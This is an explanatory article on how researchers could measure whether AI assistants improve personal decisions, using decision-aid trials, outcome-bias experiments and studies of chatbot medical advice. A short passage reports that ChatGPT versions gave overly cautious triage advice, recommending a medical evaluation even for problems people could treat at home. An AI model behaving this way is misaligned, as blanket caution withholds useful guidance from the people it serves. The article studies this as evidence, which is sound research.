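# Measuring whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's personal decisions

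## Decision aids, AI assistants and the idea of decision quality

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose chatbots that run on large language models. People use them to write, program and look things up, and also to think through personal decisions, which are choices about their own health, work, money or relationships. For example, a woman has ten days to answer a job offer in another city. The job pays more and is closer to the work she wants to do, but her mother and most of her friends live where she lives now. She describes this to an assistant and asks whether she should accept.

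Many people have conversations like hers. In a poll of 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, 21% said they use chatbots for personal guidance, rising to 42% among Generation Z (Christian Daily International, *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, November 2026). In the United States, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found that 27% of adults who use the internet turn to AI for emotional or social purposes, and that 39% of that group had used it to explore a question about career or education. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of a large sample of conversations with Claude, and that a quarter of those conversations were about work.

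Of the British users who seek personal advice from AI, 54% found it more helpful than their family and friends. This figure measures how people rated the advice, so it doesn't show whether they went on to decide well. To find that out, researchers need a definition of deciding well that doesn't depend on how much someone liked the conversation. Medical researchers have worked on such a definition for decades because patients face similar choices.

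### Preference-sensitive decisions and decision aids

The job offer is a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that it has two or more reasonable options and the best one depends on what the person cares about. Two women with the same offer and the same facts could choose differently and both be right. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013) gives the medical example of patients who may turn down chemotherapy because they want to avoid severe side effects more than they want to improve their chances of surviving in the short term. Even a doctor who knows everything about the drug has to ask the patient which matters more to them.

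Researchers developed decision aids for these situations. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the decision, gives the evidence on the benefits and harms of each option (including changing nothing) and helps people work out which matter most to them. It supplements rather than replaces a talk with a clinician, according to *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a plain-language summary from Cochrane, which publishes the main review of the field.

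The psychology of judgement gives a reason to expect decision aids to help. People tend to avoid risk when they see statistics as gains and to seek it when they see the same statistics as losses, so a patient who hears that 92 in 100 people survive an operation may choose differently from one who hears that 8 in 100 die. Decision aids encourage people to deliberate instead of going by first impressions. If the theory holds, a person who deliberates is more likely to get the facts right and to pick the option that suits her. Sepucha and colleagues also list ways an aid could do harm. An out-of-date aid could bias the choice, and some patients could feel anxious or abandoned when a clinician hands them a decision they did not expect to make.

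To see which of these things happens, researchers run randomised trials, which assign people to conditions by chance so that later differences between the groups can be attributed to the conditions. In most decision-aid trials, one group gets the aid and the other gets "usual care", which Cochrane defines broadly enough to include general information, a risk assessment, a summary of clinical guidelines, material on an unrelated topic, or nothing at all. Some trials therefore compare the aid with little or nothing, and a gain over usual care doesn't show that the aid is better than a long talk with a well-informed friend. A trial of an assistant on the job offer would have the same problem, since the result would depend on what the woman would otherwise have done, such as ringing her sister or reading about rents in the new city.

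### The process and the choice

In 2005 the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration, a group that sets quality criteria for decision aids, set out what an effective aid has to improve: the quality of the decision-making process and the quality of the choice that comes out of it. For the process, Sepucha and colleagues list five attributes. An aid should help a person to

- recognise that there is a decision to make;
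- feel informed about the options and their risks, benefits and consequences;
- be clear about what matters most to her in this decision;
- discuss her goals, concerns and preferences with her health-care provider;
- be involved in making the decision.

Nearly all the data on these attributes come from questionnaires. To measure whether people are clear about what matters, researchers ask how far they agree with the sentence "It is clear which benefits and harms matter most to me." To measure involvement, they offer five statements that range from making the final decision alone to leaving it to the doctor. After an evening with an assistant, the woman with the job offer might score well on most of these measures. She feels she understands both options, can say that being near her mother matters most to her, and regards the decision as her own. Only the talk with a provider has no obvious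 counterpart in her case, unless the assistant takes the provider's place.

Decision quality is the extent to which a choice is informed and fits the chooser's own values. Researchers have to establish each part separately.

Researchers test whether a person is informed by asking factual questions with right and wrong answers. The person's own sense of being well informed does not count. A woman considering a move to a new city, for example, would have to know what a flat costs there or how long her contract runs. When a decision involves known risks, researchers can also test whether her expectations are realistic.

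To check whether the choice fits her values, researchers ask about her goals or preferences, record which option she chose, and calculate how well it serves those goals. Suppose she says that being near her mother matters far more to her than pay, but she accepts the job anyway. Even if she knows every fact about the offer, her decision is not high quality, because it doesn't match what she said she wanted. Or suppose she declines because she wrongly believes the salary wouldn't cover the rent. Staying may well suit her values, but this decision isn't high quality either, because she based it on a false belief.

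Researchers distinguish the decision process from the choice because a person can feel informed and clear but have the facts wrong. Sepucha and colleagues still saw two open questions: whether a good process predicts a good choice, and how much weight a feeling of being informed deserves relative to a test of knowledge. Trials had done little to settle them. Of the 86 trials in the 2011 edition of the Cochrane review, 76 measured at least one of the attributes and none measured all of them. Researchers tested knowledge in 59 trials and asked people whether they felt informed in 55, but checked whether choices matched people's values in only 13.

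The framework is also limited to choices between reasonable options, such as whether to start a statin. Sepucha and colleagues exclude decisions where the main difficulty is carrying them out, such as quitting smoking or losing weight, because people may need different support for those. This limit matters for assistants because users bring them both kinds of problem, often in the same conversation.

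### Why one outcome does not show whether a person decided well

Sepucha and colleagues argue that preference-sensitive decisions can't be judged by how patients fare afterward, which is how most fields of health research judge treatments. Usually no single option is clearly superior, and a common measure such as length of life ignores that patients differ in how much of it they would give up for a better quality of life. The outcomes of most such decisions also depend on luck, so the decisions should be evaluated by the odds of each outcome.

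The quality of a decision depends on what the person knew when making it, as a small gamble shows. A man can take $200 for certain, or an 80% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of nothing. The gamble pays 0.8 × $300 = $240 on average, $40 more than the certain sum. If 100 people take it, about 20 will leave with nothing, though they made the same decision on the same information as the 80 or so who won. Someone who needs $200 for rent by Friday could sensibly take the certain money, because the stakes matter as well as the odds, but she too would be reasoning only from what she knew beforehand.

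The gamble comes from *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), which quotes the decision theorist Ward Edwards as saying that the verdict on a decision must depend "on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Edwards called this a very familiar elementary point, but Baron and Hershey found that people outside the profession do not follow it. Forty participants rated the quality of the man's thinking on a scale from −30 to 30, knowing that a fair roulette wheel settled the result and that he had no more information than they did. When he took the gamble, they gave him 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the sure $200 instead, his average rating still depended on the result of the gamble. It was 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

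Ratings of medical decisions showed the same pattern. In the first experiment, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain who could have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The gap was smaller when the patient had decided for himself (1.00 against 0.75). Baron and Hershey questioned eight of the students afterwards. Seven said that outcomes should not count, but the ratings of those seven still showed the bias.

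The students may have taken "a bad decision" to mean "a decision that ended badly", as people do in ordinary speech, or they may have blamed the physician for clumsy surgery. Baron and Hershey addressed both possibilities in a later experiment. They told participants that the physician who made the decision never performed the procedure and knew nothing the participants did not know, and they kept only the ratings of participants who agreed that outcomes should not matter. The gap shrank to 2.9 points on the 60-point scale but did not disappear.

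The first experiment was very small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online and committed to the main analyses in advance. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. On average, participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a much larger gap than in 1988. Among the 44 participants who said outcomes should not count, the average ratings were 1.71 and 0.96.

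Seven of Baron and Hershey's eight students rejected outcomes as a standard for judging decisions, whereas most people in Aiyer and colleagues' replication thought people should take outcomes into account. The principle that a bet is good or bad before its result is known is sound, but it is a specialist's principle, so a researcher who asks ordinary people whether they made a good decision cannot assume that they share it. The replication had no group that read the case without an ending, so Aiyer and colleagues cannot tell whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

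Outcomes have legitimate uses. Baron and Hershey point out that a result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew. An outsider who hears only that the woman's new employer went bankrupt after three months can reasonably suspect that she overlooked a warning. If he already knows everything she knew when she accepted the job, he learns nothing more about her decision from the bankruptcy. People can also learn about the odds from a run of similar decisions, and the average results of many people who decided with and without help can be evidence about the help, but the woman's one year in the new city is not enough to judge the quality of her decision.

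This affects when researchers should ask their questions. In a 2010 paper that Sepucha and colleagues discuss, Elwyn and Miron-Shatz argued for measuring the decision process before and immediately after people use a decision aid, when the outcome cannot yet affect what they remember. Other researchers want later measurements as well, arguing that people keep reinterpreting a decision long after they make it.

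### What the trials of decision aids found

The largest body of evidence on this is a Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024). It pooled 209 randomised trials, with 107,698 participants, that compared a decision aid with usual care and were published by March 2022. About half of the trials were new since the previous edition. They covered 71 decisions, most commonly about heart and circulation treatments, cancer screening and cancer treatments, followed by mental health treatments and joint replacement.

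The table gives the main pooled results. A mean difference is the gap between the two groups' average scores, in points out of 100. A risk ratio compares how common an outcome is in the two groups, so 1 means no difference and 2 means twice as common with the aid. The 95% confidence interval is the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well. The last column gives the reviewers' judgment of how reliable each result is.

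| Measure | Decision aid compared with usual care (95% confidence interval) | Trials (participants) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 (25,492) | High |
| Accurate perception of risks | Risk ratio 1.94 (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 (7,796) | High |
| Choice informed and in line with values | Risk ratio 1.75 (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 (9,377) | Moderate |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3 lower) | 58 (12,104) | High |
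| Feeling unclear about values | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7 lower) | 55 (11,880) | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | Risk ratio 0.72 (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 (4,348) | High |
| Decision regret | 1.2 points lower (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher): no difference | 22 (3,707) | High |

The finding on knowledge is the best supported. A gain of 11.9 points out of 100 would mean two or three more right answers on a 20-question test. The estimate has stayed similar as evidence has accumulated; it was 13.8 points in the 2011 edition, with 26 trials. People who used an aid were also nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks.

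Value congruence, the agreement between what people say matters to them and what they choose, is closer to what we most want to know about the woman's decision, but the evidence on it is weaker. A risk ratio of 1.75 would mean that the number of people making an informed choice that fitted their values rose from 20 to 35 in 100, or from 40 to 70, depending on the rate under usual care. Cochrane attributes the "moderate" rating to the small share of trials behind the result, 21 out of 209. Sepucha and colleagues noticed that most of the studies behind the corresponding figure in the 2011 edition used a composite score, which in some of them combined knowledge, a feeling of clarity and a settled intention. Such a score can rise even if people's choices match their goals no better than before.

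Scores for feeling uninformed fell by about 10 points, and scores for feeling unclear about one's values fell by about 8. Both are self-reported, so a weakness in the trials matters more here. For 161 of the 209 trials, Stacey and colleagues could not tell from the published account whether participants and staff knew who was in which group. People who know they have received a special leaflet may say they feel better informed partly for that reason, but knowing this is less likely to make them answer a factual question correctly. The reviewers rated 34 trials at high risk of bias on at least one count, and for 100 they could not rule out that the investigators had reported only some of their results.

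Regret did not change. The interval runs from about 3 points lower to half a point higher, so any effect on the average person is small. In the other rows, people knew more and probably chose more in line with their values, yet they regretted their decisions about as much as everyone else. Either regret depends on something other than decision quality, such as luck in how the decision turned out, or the choices improved too little to change regret measurably.

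Consultations were no longer when patients used the decision aid beforehand, and only 1.5 minutes longer when they used it with the clinician. Trials published since the previous edition found effects in the same direction as older trials, so the results do not depend on one generation of aids.

### From one decision to any decision

The makers of a decision aid work on a single decision. They know the options in advance, can look up what happened to patients who chose each one, and can write a test of the facts patients should know. Writing these tests is already laborious. In the trials that Sepucha and colleagues examined, investigators had written 36 of the 59 knowledge tests specifically for the study. An AI assistant has no fixed subject. The woman asks it about her job offer, the next user about a knee operation and another about a marriage, and no leaflet lists the facts that someone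 in her position should know before answering the employer.

Questions about feelings are much easier to reuse across decisions, because people can say whether they feel informed, or clear about what matters to them, whatever they are deciding. But an assistant could improve those scores with fluent, reassuring answers that teach people nothing true about their options. A knowledge test and a check of the choice against the person's values would catch this, but researchers have so far had to build those measures separately for each decision. The question is which of them can be adapted to an assistant that discusses any topic.

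## Knowledge and realistic expectations

To test knowledge in a decision-aid trial, researchers list the facts a person should know about each option, turn them into questions (mostly multiple choice or true-or-false) and mark the answers against the medical evidence. For the bypass operation in Baron and Hershey's experiment, a test might ask what the operation relieves, what a patient can expect without it, and how many patients in 100 die from it (the correct answer is 8).

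The last question measures realistic expectations, meaning whether a person's estimate of the chance of a benefit or harm is close to the rate researchers have observed. It needs a separate score because people can know that an operation carries a risk of death and still misjudge that risk by a factor of ten. Sepucha and colleagues found such questions in 21 of the 86 trials they examined. Decision aids corrected people's expectations more when they gave the chances in numbers rather than words, perhaps because "a small risk" means 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 10 to another.

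Most investigators write their own test, and only two of the tests that Sepucha and colleagues found, both about breast cancer, had a name that other researchers could look up. Both groups in a trial take the same test, so they can be compared with each other, but results from different trials are hard to compare. If one team asks easy questions and people under usual care score 85 out of 100, its aid can add at most 15 points. Another team with harder questions might see scores rise from 40 to 65, and its aid would look better even if both sets of readers ended up knowing the same things. A team that writes both the aid and the test may also ask mainly about what the aid covers. The Cochrane result of about 12 points is therefore better evidence that aids teach people something than of how much they teach. Sepucha and others have since published reusable tests for decisions about treating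 knee or hip arthritis, treating a herniated disc, and breast cancer surgery.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Asking people whether they feel informed avoids this work, since a statement such as "I understand the options for treatment of X" suits almost any decision. But their answers can be a poor guide to what they know. Suppose the woman's new job pays £8,000 a year more, and after an hour with an assistant she strongly agrees that she understands her options. She expects about £670 more a month because she divided £8,000 by twelve without asking about tax, and the assistant didn't mention it. If tax and national insurance take 28% of the raise, she will get £480 a month, and if a flat like hers costs £550 a month more in the new city, she will be £70 a month worse off. She would get a question about her pay wrong. A more anxious person with all the right figures might disagree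 with the same statement because she knows how much she hasn't checked.

Large studies of assistants still rely on how participants say they feel. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial in Google's Health App. Google offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used the agents were more likely than those who used the chatbot to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians who read the conversations also rated the agents' help as more comprehensive. These results are useful, but they don't show what participants knew after the conversation.

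### A knowledge test for the job offer

A short test for the woman with the job offer might look like this:

1. How much more will you take home each month, after tax, if you accept?
2. How much notice do you have to give your present employer?
3. What does it cost to rent a one-bedroom flat within half an hour of the new office?
4. What is the chance that you will still work for the new employer in two years?
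5. Is living near your mother worth more to you than doing the work you want to do?

The first two questions each have one right answer, found in the offer letter, the tax tables and her current contract. Rents vary by street and by month, so for the rent question a researcher could accept any figure within the middle half of current listings.

Answering the fourth question requires a forecast. For an operation, researchers can look up what happened to earlier patients. For the job, they might find the share of recruits who leave similar firms within two years, but someone has to decide which firms are similar, and the woman knows things about herself that the figures leave out. Her outcome alone can't show whether she had the odds right. With many participants, though, researchers can measure how realistic the group's expectations are by checking whether about 80% of those who gave themselves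 an 80% chance of staying are still in the job two years later.

Nobody can mark the fifth question. It asks what she cares about, and only she can answer it.

Even the easy questions take more work here than in medicine. Researchers can check every patient's answer about an operation's death rate against the same figure, but job offers differ in contract, salary and city, so researchers would have to prepare separate answers for each participant.

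### What people learned when they asked a language model

The most detailed test of what people take away from an assistant comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 British adults received descriptions of people who fall ill at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best next step, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

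Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a next step and naming the conditions behind the choice. Three groups had to consult a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) at least once per scenario. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, for most a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers per group and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The control group's figures in the table come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a news report on the trial.

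| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Participant names one in the final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | 47% |
| Model alone picks the best next step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Participant picks the best next step | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | about 43% |

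On their own, the models identified a relevant condition nearly every time, but people who used them did so less often than people who looked things up for themselves. The two groups performed equally on the next step.

Participants often left out facts the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16 of them. Participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

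More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but at most about a third of final answers included one. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct, and participants then listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

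Participants' opinions of the technology did not reveal any of this. Those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, and were about as confident in their answers as the control group.

Two methods without human participants would have missed the problem as well. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and did badly on different scenarios than people did. A developer who tests an assistant only on simulated users could easily conclude that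 it informs people well.

The trial has three limitations. The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real pain in her side may describe it more fully than someone paid £2.25 to work from a written scenario. The doctors chose scenarios with a clearly best next step, so the trial tested whether people were informed but not whether their choices fitted their values. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old.

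### Other tools and newer models

Newer models have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues expected this but could not say whether real users would benefit. Two smaller trials from the same period help separate the possible causes of failure.

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, showed 600 people in Germany the symptoms of a real patient and asked whether to go to an emergency room, see a doctor or treat the problem at home. Participants then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%. The researchers had entered the whole case into ChatGPT themselves, so the lack of improvement can't be due to participants leaving out symptoms. ChatGPT's advice may have been too cautious to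 help. In a later test of ChatGPT versions up to GPT-5, described in HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, most versions always recommended a medical evaluation, even for problems people could treat at home. Because such advice doesn't vary with the symptoms, it gives people little information about their own case.

Simmich (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, used questions closer to those about tax and notice periods. Ninety-seven adults in Queensland had to find facts about health services and benefits using either Microsoft's Copilot assistant or Google's search engine. Copilot users did clearly better on two of the eight tasks. In one of these, 84% of them named the right service for aged-care applications, compared with 58% of Google users. The other six tasks showed no clear difference. Google users gave the correct helpline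 number more often (38 of 48, against 28 of 44), but that gap could be due to chance. Participants were more willing to adopt Google, even though Copilot served them at least as well overall, which is the reverse of what happened with GPT-4o in Britain.

Research on 2026 models has mostly tested them without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 and found that it recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six leading models on 60 of the released cases and found that 81.8% of the answers fell within the range doctors considered acceptable. On the four clearest emergencies, the models' failure rate ranged from 16.7% to 50.0% depending on the format of the question. Users don't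 ask questions in a set format, so a single accuracy figure for a model is a weak basis for predicting what they will learn from it. Evidence on users themselves is more limited. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mainly on self-reported use and opinions.

### How correct advice can lead to a worse choice

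In these trials people went wrong because the advice was poor or because they and the model misunderstood each other. A better assistant could fix both. But Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that correct advice can also make choices worse, even if the person understands it fully and trusts it exactly as much as she should. Their model works like this:

1. A person has to choose without knowing which of several situations she is in. She can find out more, but that takes effort.
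2. She looks further only if she expects a better choice to be worth the effort.
3. Free advice arrives before she starts looking, and makes some situations more likely and others less.
4. She reconsiders whether to look. If what remains to be discovered no longer seems worth the effort, she stops.
5. If the search she has given up would have told her more of use than the advice did, her choice will be worse on average.

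Chen and colleagues give a medical example. Of every 100 patients, 30 have a mild illness for which treatment is worth 1 point, 60 have a condition that makes treatment harmful (−3 points), and 10 have a severe illness for which treatment is worth 3 points. No treatment is worth 0. Treating everyone would yield 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = −1.2 points on average, so it is better to run tests first. The best amount of testing takes 0.244 points of effort and leads to choices worth 0.364 points on average.

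Now an AI system identifies the severe cases without error, and those patients get treatment at once. For each of the other 90, the chance of a mild illness is one in three and the chance of harm from treatment is two in three. Telling the two apart with certainty would add a third of a point on average but require about 0.64 points of effort, and no partial test justifies its effort either. So the testing stops, and none of the 90 gets treatment. The choices now yield 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 points on average, 17.6% less than without the AI. The loss falls on the patients with mild illness, some of whom the tests would have found. Before the advice, the tests were worth running because they could also catch severe cases.

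The woman with the job offer could lose out in the same way. She had planned to spend an afternoon phoning the firm's former employees to find out whether it is in financial trouble and whether the hours are bearable. The assistant correctly tells her that the firm's finances are sound. Asking about the hours alone no longer seems worth an afternoon, so she doesn't phone anyone and accepts a job she would have refused had she known the hours.

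In general, whether advice can do harm depends on a function G, where G(p) is the average worth of the choice a person makes if she starts with beliefs p and then looks as far as she finds worthwhile. Advice moves her to new beliefs p₁, p₂, …, with probabilities a₁, a₂, …, and these new beliefs average out to p. It changes the average worth of her choice by a₁G(p₁) + a₂G(p₂) + … − G(p). If G is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points, no advice lowers the average worth of her choice. If G isn't convex, some advice with just two possible messages will, at least for some starting beliefs.

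Chen and colleagues prove that advice cannot make decisions worse when only two situations are possible, because everything the person could learn then bears on the same question. Advice that reveals everything also does no harm, because the person has nothing left to look for. But as advice goes from uninformative to complete, decision quality can fall before it rises. An improved assistant could therefore leave some users worse off than its predecessor did, until it is good enough to replace the searching it discourages them from doing.

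Whether this counts as harm depends on how much the effort matters. After subtracting effort, the net score of the patients in the example rises from 0.12 points to 0.30. Most people would gladly make that trade when choosing a restaurant. For an operation or a move to another city, an afternoon of phone calls is small compared with years of living with the result. People may stop too early if they give the immediate effort more weight than they later would. The model also assumes a perfectly rational person, and Chen and colleagues did not test it on people. Researchers could test it by recording what people look up after they close the assistant.

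### How much a person needs to know

Knowledge is only a means to a good choice, and people can choose well on a few key facts. If the woman wouldn't leave her seriously ill mother at any salary, she doesn't need to know the rents in the new city. A score of one out of five on knowledge would not make staying a worse decision. Bean and colleagues' trial gives this objection some support: the control group was clearly better at naming the illness but no better at choosing where to go for help. Sepucha and colleagues also left open how much and what kind of knowledge a good decision requires.

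The objection is a good reason not to treat a high score as the goal, but the test is still useful because a false belief about a key fact can ruin a decision. Suppose the woman accepts because she expects to be £670 a month better off, and would refuse if she knew she would be £70 worse off. Her choice would be uninformed even if she got every other question right. Some trials count everyone above a preset pass mark as informed, which would include her. A better test would concentrate on facts that could change the choice, and researchers can identify some of these by asking her what she would do if the answer were different. The test would still need some breadth, because she can't say whether a clause that makes her repay her moving costs matters to her if she has never heard of it.

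The important facts also differ from person to person. Rent matters a lot to someone moving for the money but very little to someone who would take the job at a loss, so researchers can't tell how serious a wrong answer is until they know what the person cares about.

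## Agreement between a person's values and their choice

To measure value congruence, researchers usually find out what a person wants, record what she chose and calculate how well the two match. They can do each step in more than one way. They can ask the woman with the job offer how much she wants to be near her mother, or ask directly how she feels about moving. They can record what she says she will do or wait to see what she does, and the two may differ if she accepts on Monday and withdraws on Friday. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier reviews and shows that practice varies a good deal. In a 2015 review of decision-aid trials, 72% of studies used the option people said they preferred. In a 2010 review of medical decisions more broadly, 80% used the treatment people actually had.

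Some trials report only how many people chose each option, which shows whether an aid changed choices but not whether it improved them. Villain, Downham and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Online Interactive Decision Tools on Women’s Decision-Making*, pooled trials of online tools about breast cancer screening. Tools that adapted some of their content, without assessing each user individually, raised the share of women who made an informed choice (risk ratio 1.60) and the share who intended to skip screening (risk ratio 1.88). A measure of value congruence favours neither option, so the second result doesn't count against the tools, although an official who wants high attendance would call it a failure. The risk ratio of 1.60 for informed choice is an average of effects that differed greatly between trials.

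### Matching an attitude or a preference

The simplest calculation is the share of people who got the option they said they wanted. In two of the trials that Sepucha and colleagues examined, investigators asked patients which treatment they wanted and counted how many received it. In a hospital this can reveal a failure, because a doctor may keep a patient from getting the treatment they want. But the woman answers the employer herself, so her choice would almost always match what she said she wanted.

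Trials of decision aids more often use the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which Marteau and colleagues published in 2001. It combines three things:

- knowledge, from eight multiple-choice questions with a pass mark;
- attitude, from four ratings of a screening test on seven-point scales;
- uptake, meaning whether the person had the test.

A choice counts as informed if the person passes the knowledge test and her action matches her attitude. This means that she accepts the test she was offered if her attitude toward it is positive, and declines it if her attitude is negative.

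Researchers could adapt this to the job offer by asking the woman to rate accepting it on scales such as harmful to beneficial, for a total between 4 and 28. Under the cut-off that Sprosen and colleagues give, a total above 22 is a positive attitude, so if she knows the facts and accepts, her choice would count as informed at 23 but not at 22. Sprosen and colleagues report that cut-offs vary between studies, and that critics object to reducing attitudes to yes or no and to leaving out whether the person deliberated.

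A Norwegian version for prenatal testing partly addresses these objections. *Translation and adaptation of the multidimensional measure of informed choice* (2026) describes added questions on deliberation and a third category for neutral attitudes, which researchers leave out of the informed-choice score. But this excludes many people who are torn between the options, and such people are probably more likely than others to ask an assistant for help.

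The measure has a more basic fault when used to evaluate assistants, because it compares how the woman feels about accepting the job with whether she accepted it. If an assistant talks her into feeling enthusiastic and she takes the job, the choice will count as consistent with her values even if the job gives her little of what she wanted.

### Ranking and weighting what matters

Researchers can measure agreement between a person's values and their choice by asking what the person wants from any option before asking about the options themselves. Under the top-ranked-attribute rule, the person ranks what matters to them, and their choice is congruent if they pick the option that does best on the first item. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* for a choice between surgery and radiotherapy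 for early lung cancer. Because the two treatments offered about equal chances of survival, they used the second-ranked attribute for people who ranked survival first.

Weighted scoring, also called multicriteria decision analysis, uses the whole list:

1. The person lists what matters to her in the decision.
2. She gives each item a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. She scores each option on each item, here from 0 to 10.
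4. The researcher multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

For an option with scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ and weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the total is

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

The choice is congruent if the person picks the option with the highest total. The woman's answers might look like this:

| What matters to her | Weight | Staying | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family time | 0.40 | 7 | 5 |
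| Pay | 0.35 | 4 | 8 |
| Growth in her work | 0.25 | 3 | 7 |
| **Weighted total** | | **4.95** | **6.55** |

Staying scores 0.40 × 7 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.95, and moving scores 0.40 × 5 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.25 × 7 = 6.55, so she should move according to weighted scoring. She should stay according to the top-ranked-attribute rule, because family time has the largest weight and staying scores higher on it. Two researchers with the same answers from her could therefore disagree about whether accepting the job was a good decision.

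They disagree because weighted scoring lets a gain on one item make up for a loss on another. Moving lowers her score on family time by 2 points and raises her score on each of the other items by 4. If w is the share of the total weight given to family time, moving is ahead by 4(1 − w) − 2w = 4 − 6w, so staying wins only if w is more than two-thirds. Weighted scoring is sensible if she would happily give up some visits for a better job, but the top-ranked-attribute rule describes her better if she wouldn't leave a seriously ill mother at any salary. Researchers need to ask which is true of her before they choose a rule.

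The scores also depend on what the person knows. The woman gave moving 8 for pay before she had counted tax and the higher rent. Once she knows that she would be £70 a month worse off, she might lower that score to 3. Moving would then total 4.80, just behind staying, so the congruent choice would change even though her weights had not. A value-congruence score is therefore hard to interpret without a knowledge test. Yet only 27% of the studies in the 2010 review that Sprosen and colleagues cite measured both, rising to 49% in a 2015 update.

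A fixed list of items can leave out what matters most, as Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues warn in *Clarifying Values* (2021). If a researcher offers the woman only family time, pay and growth, she can't report that she is afraid of living alone.

### Predicting choices from values

Regression avoids the need to choose weights in advance. O'Connor in 1999 and Légaré in 2008, both with colleagues, asked people about their goals and then calculated how well those goals explained what they chose. For 200 people with job offers, the equation might be

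log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁F + b₂P + b₃G,

where p is the chance that a person accepts, F, P and G are her ratings of the importance of family time, pay and growth, and the b's are numbers that the researcher estimates from everyone's answers. If the ratings predict choices better among people who used an assistant than among people who didn't, the assistant may have helped them to act on their values.

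This method is more informative about groups than about individuals, and it takes people's actual behaviour as the standard. If most of the 200 people forget about rent and accept whenever the salary is high, that will count in the equation as the normal way for someone who values pay to choose. The method also works best when everyone faces the same options, as patients do when they choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Job offers vary more, since one may take a person away from her family and another may take someone back to his.

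Weighted scoring handles such differences better because each person lists their own concerns and scores their own options. It is also the easiest of these methods to adapt to an assistant that people can ask about anything. Medical researchers have used it less for this purpose than simple matching and regression, which were used in 49% and 44% of the studies in the 2010 review. Only 4% of those studies reported whether choices were both informed and in line with values.

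### Exercises that help people work out their values

Many decision aids include values clarification, an exercise that helps people sort out what matters to them in a decision. Some exercises ask users to list pros and cons, others to divide a fixed number of points among their concerns or to talk the decision over with someone. Witteman and colleagues searched for randomised trials that isolated the effect of the exercise from that of the rest of the aid and found 33 articles testing 43 methods.

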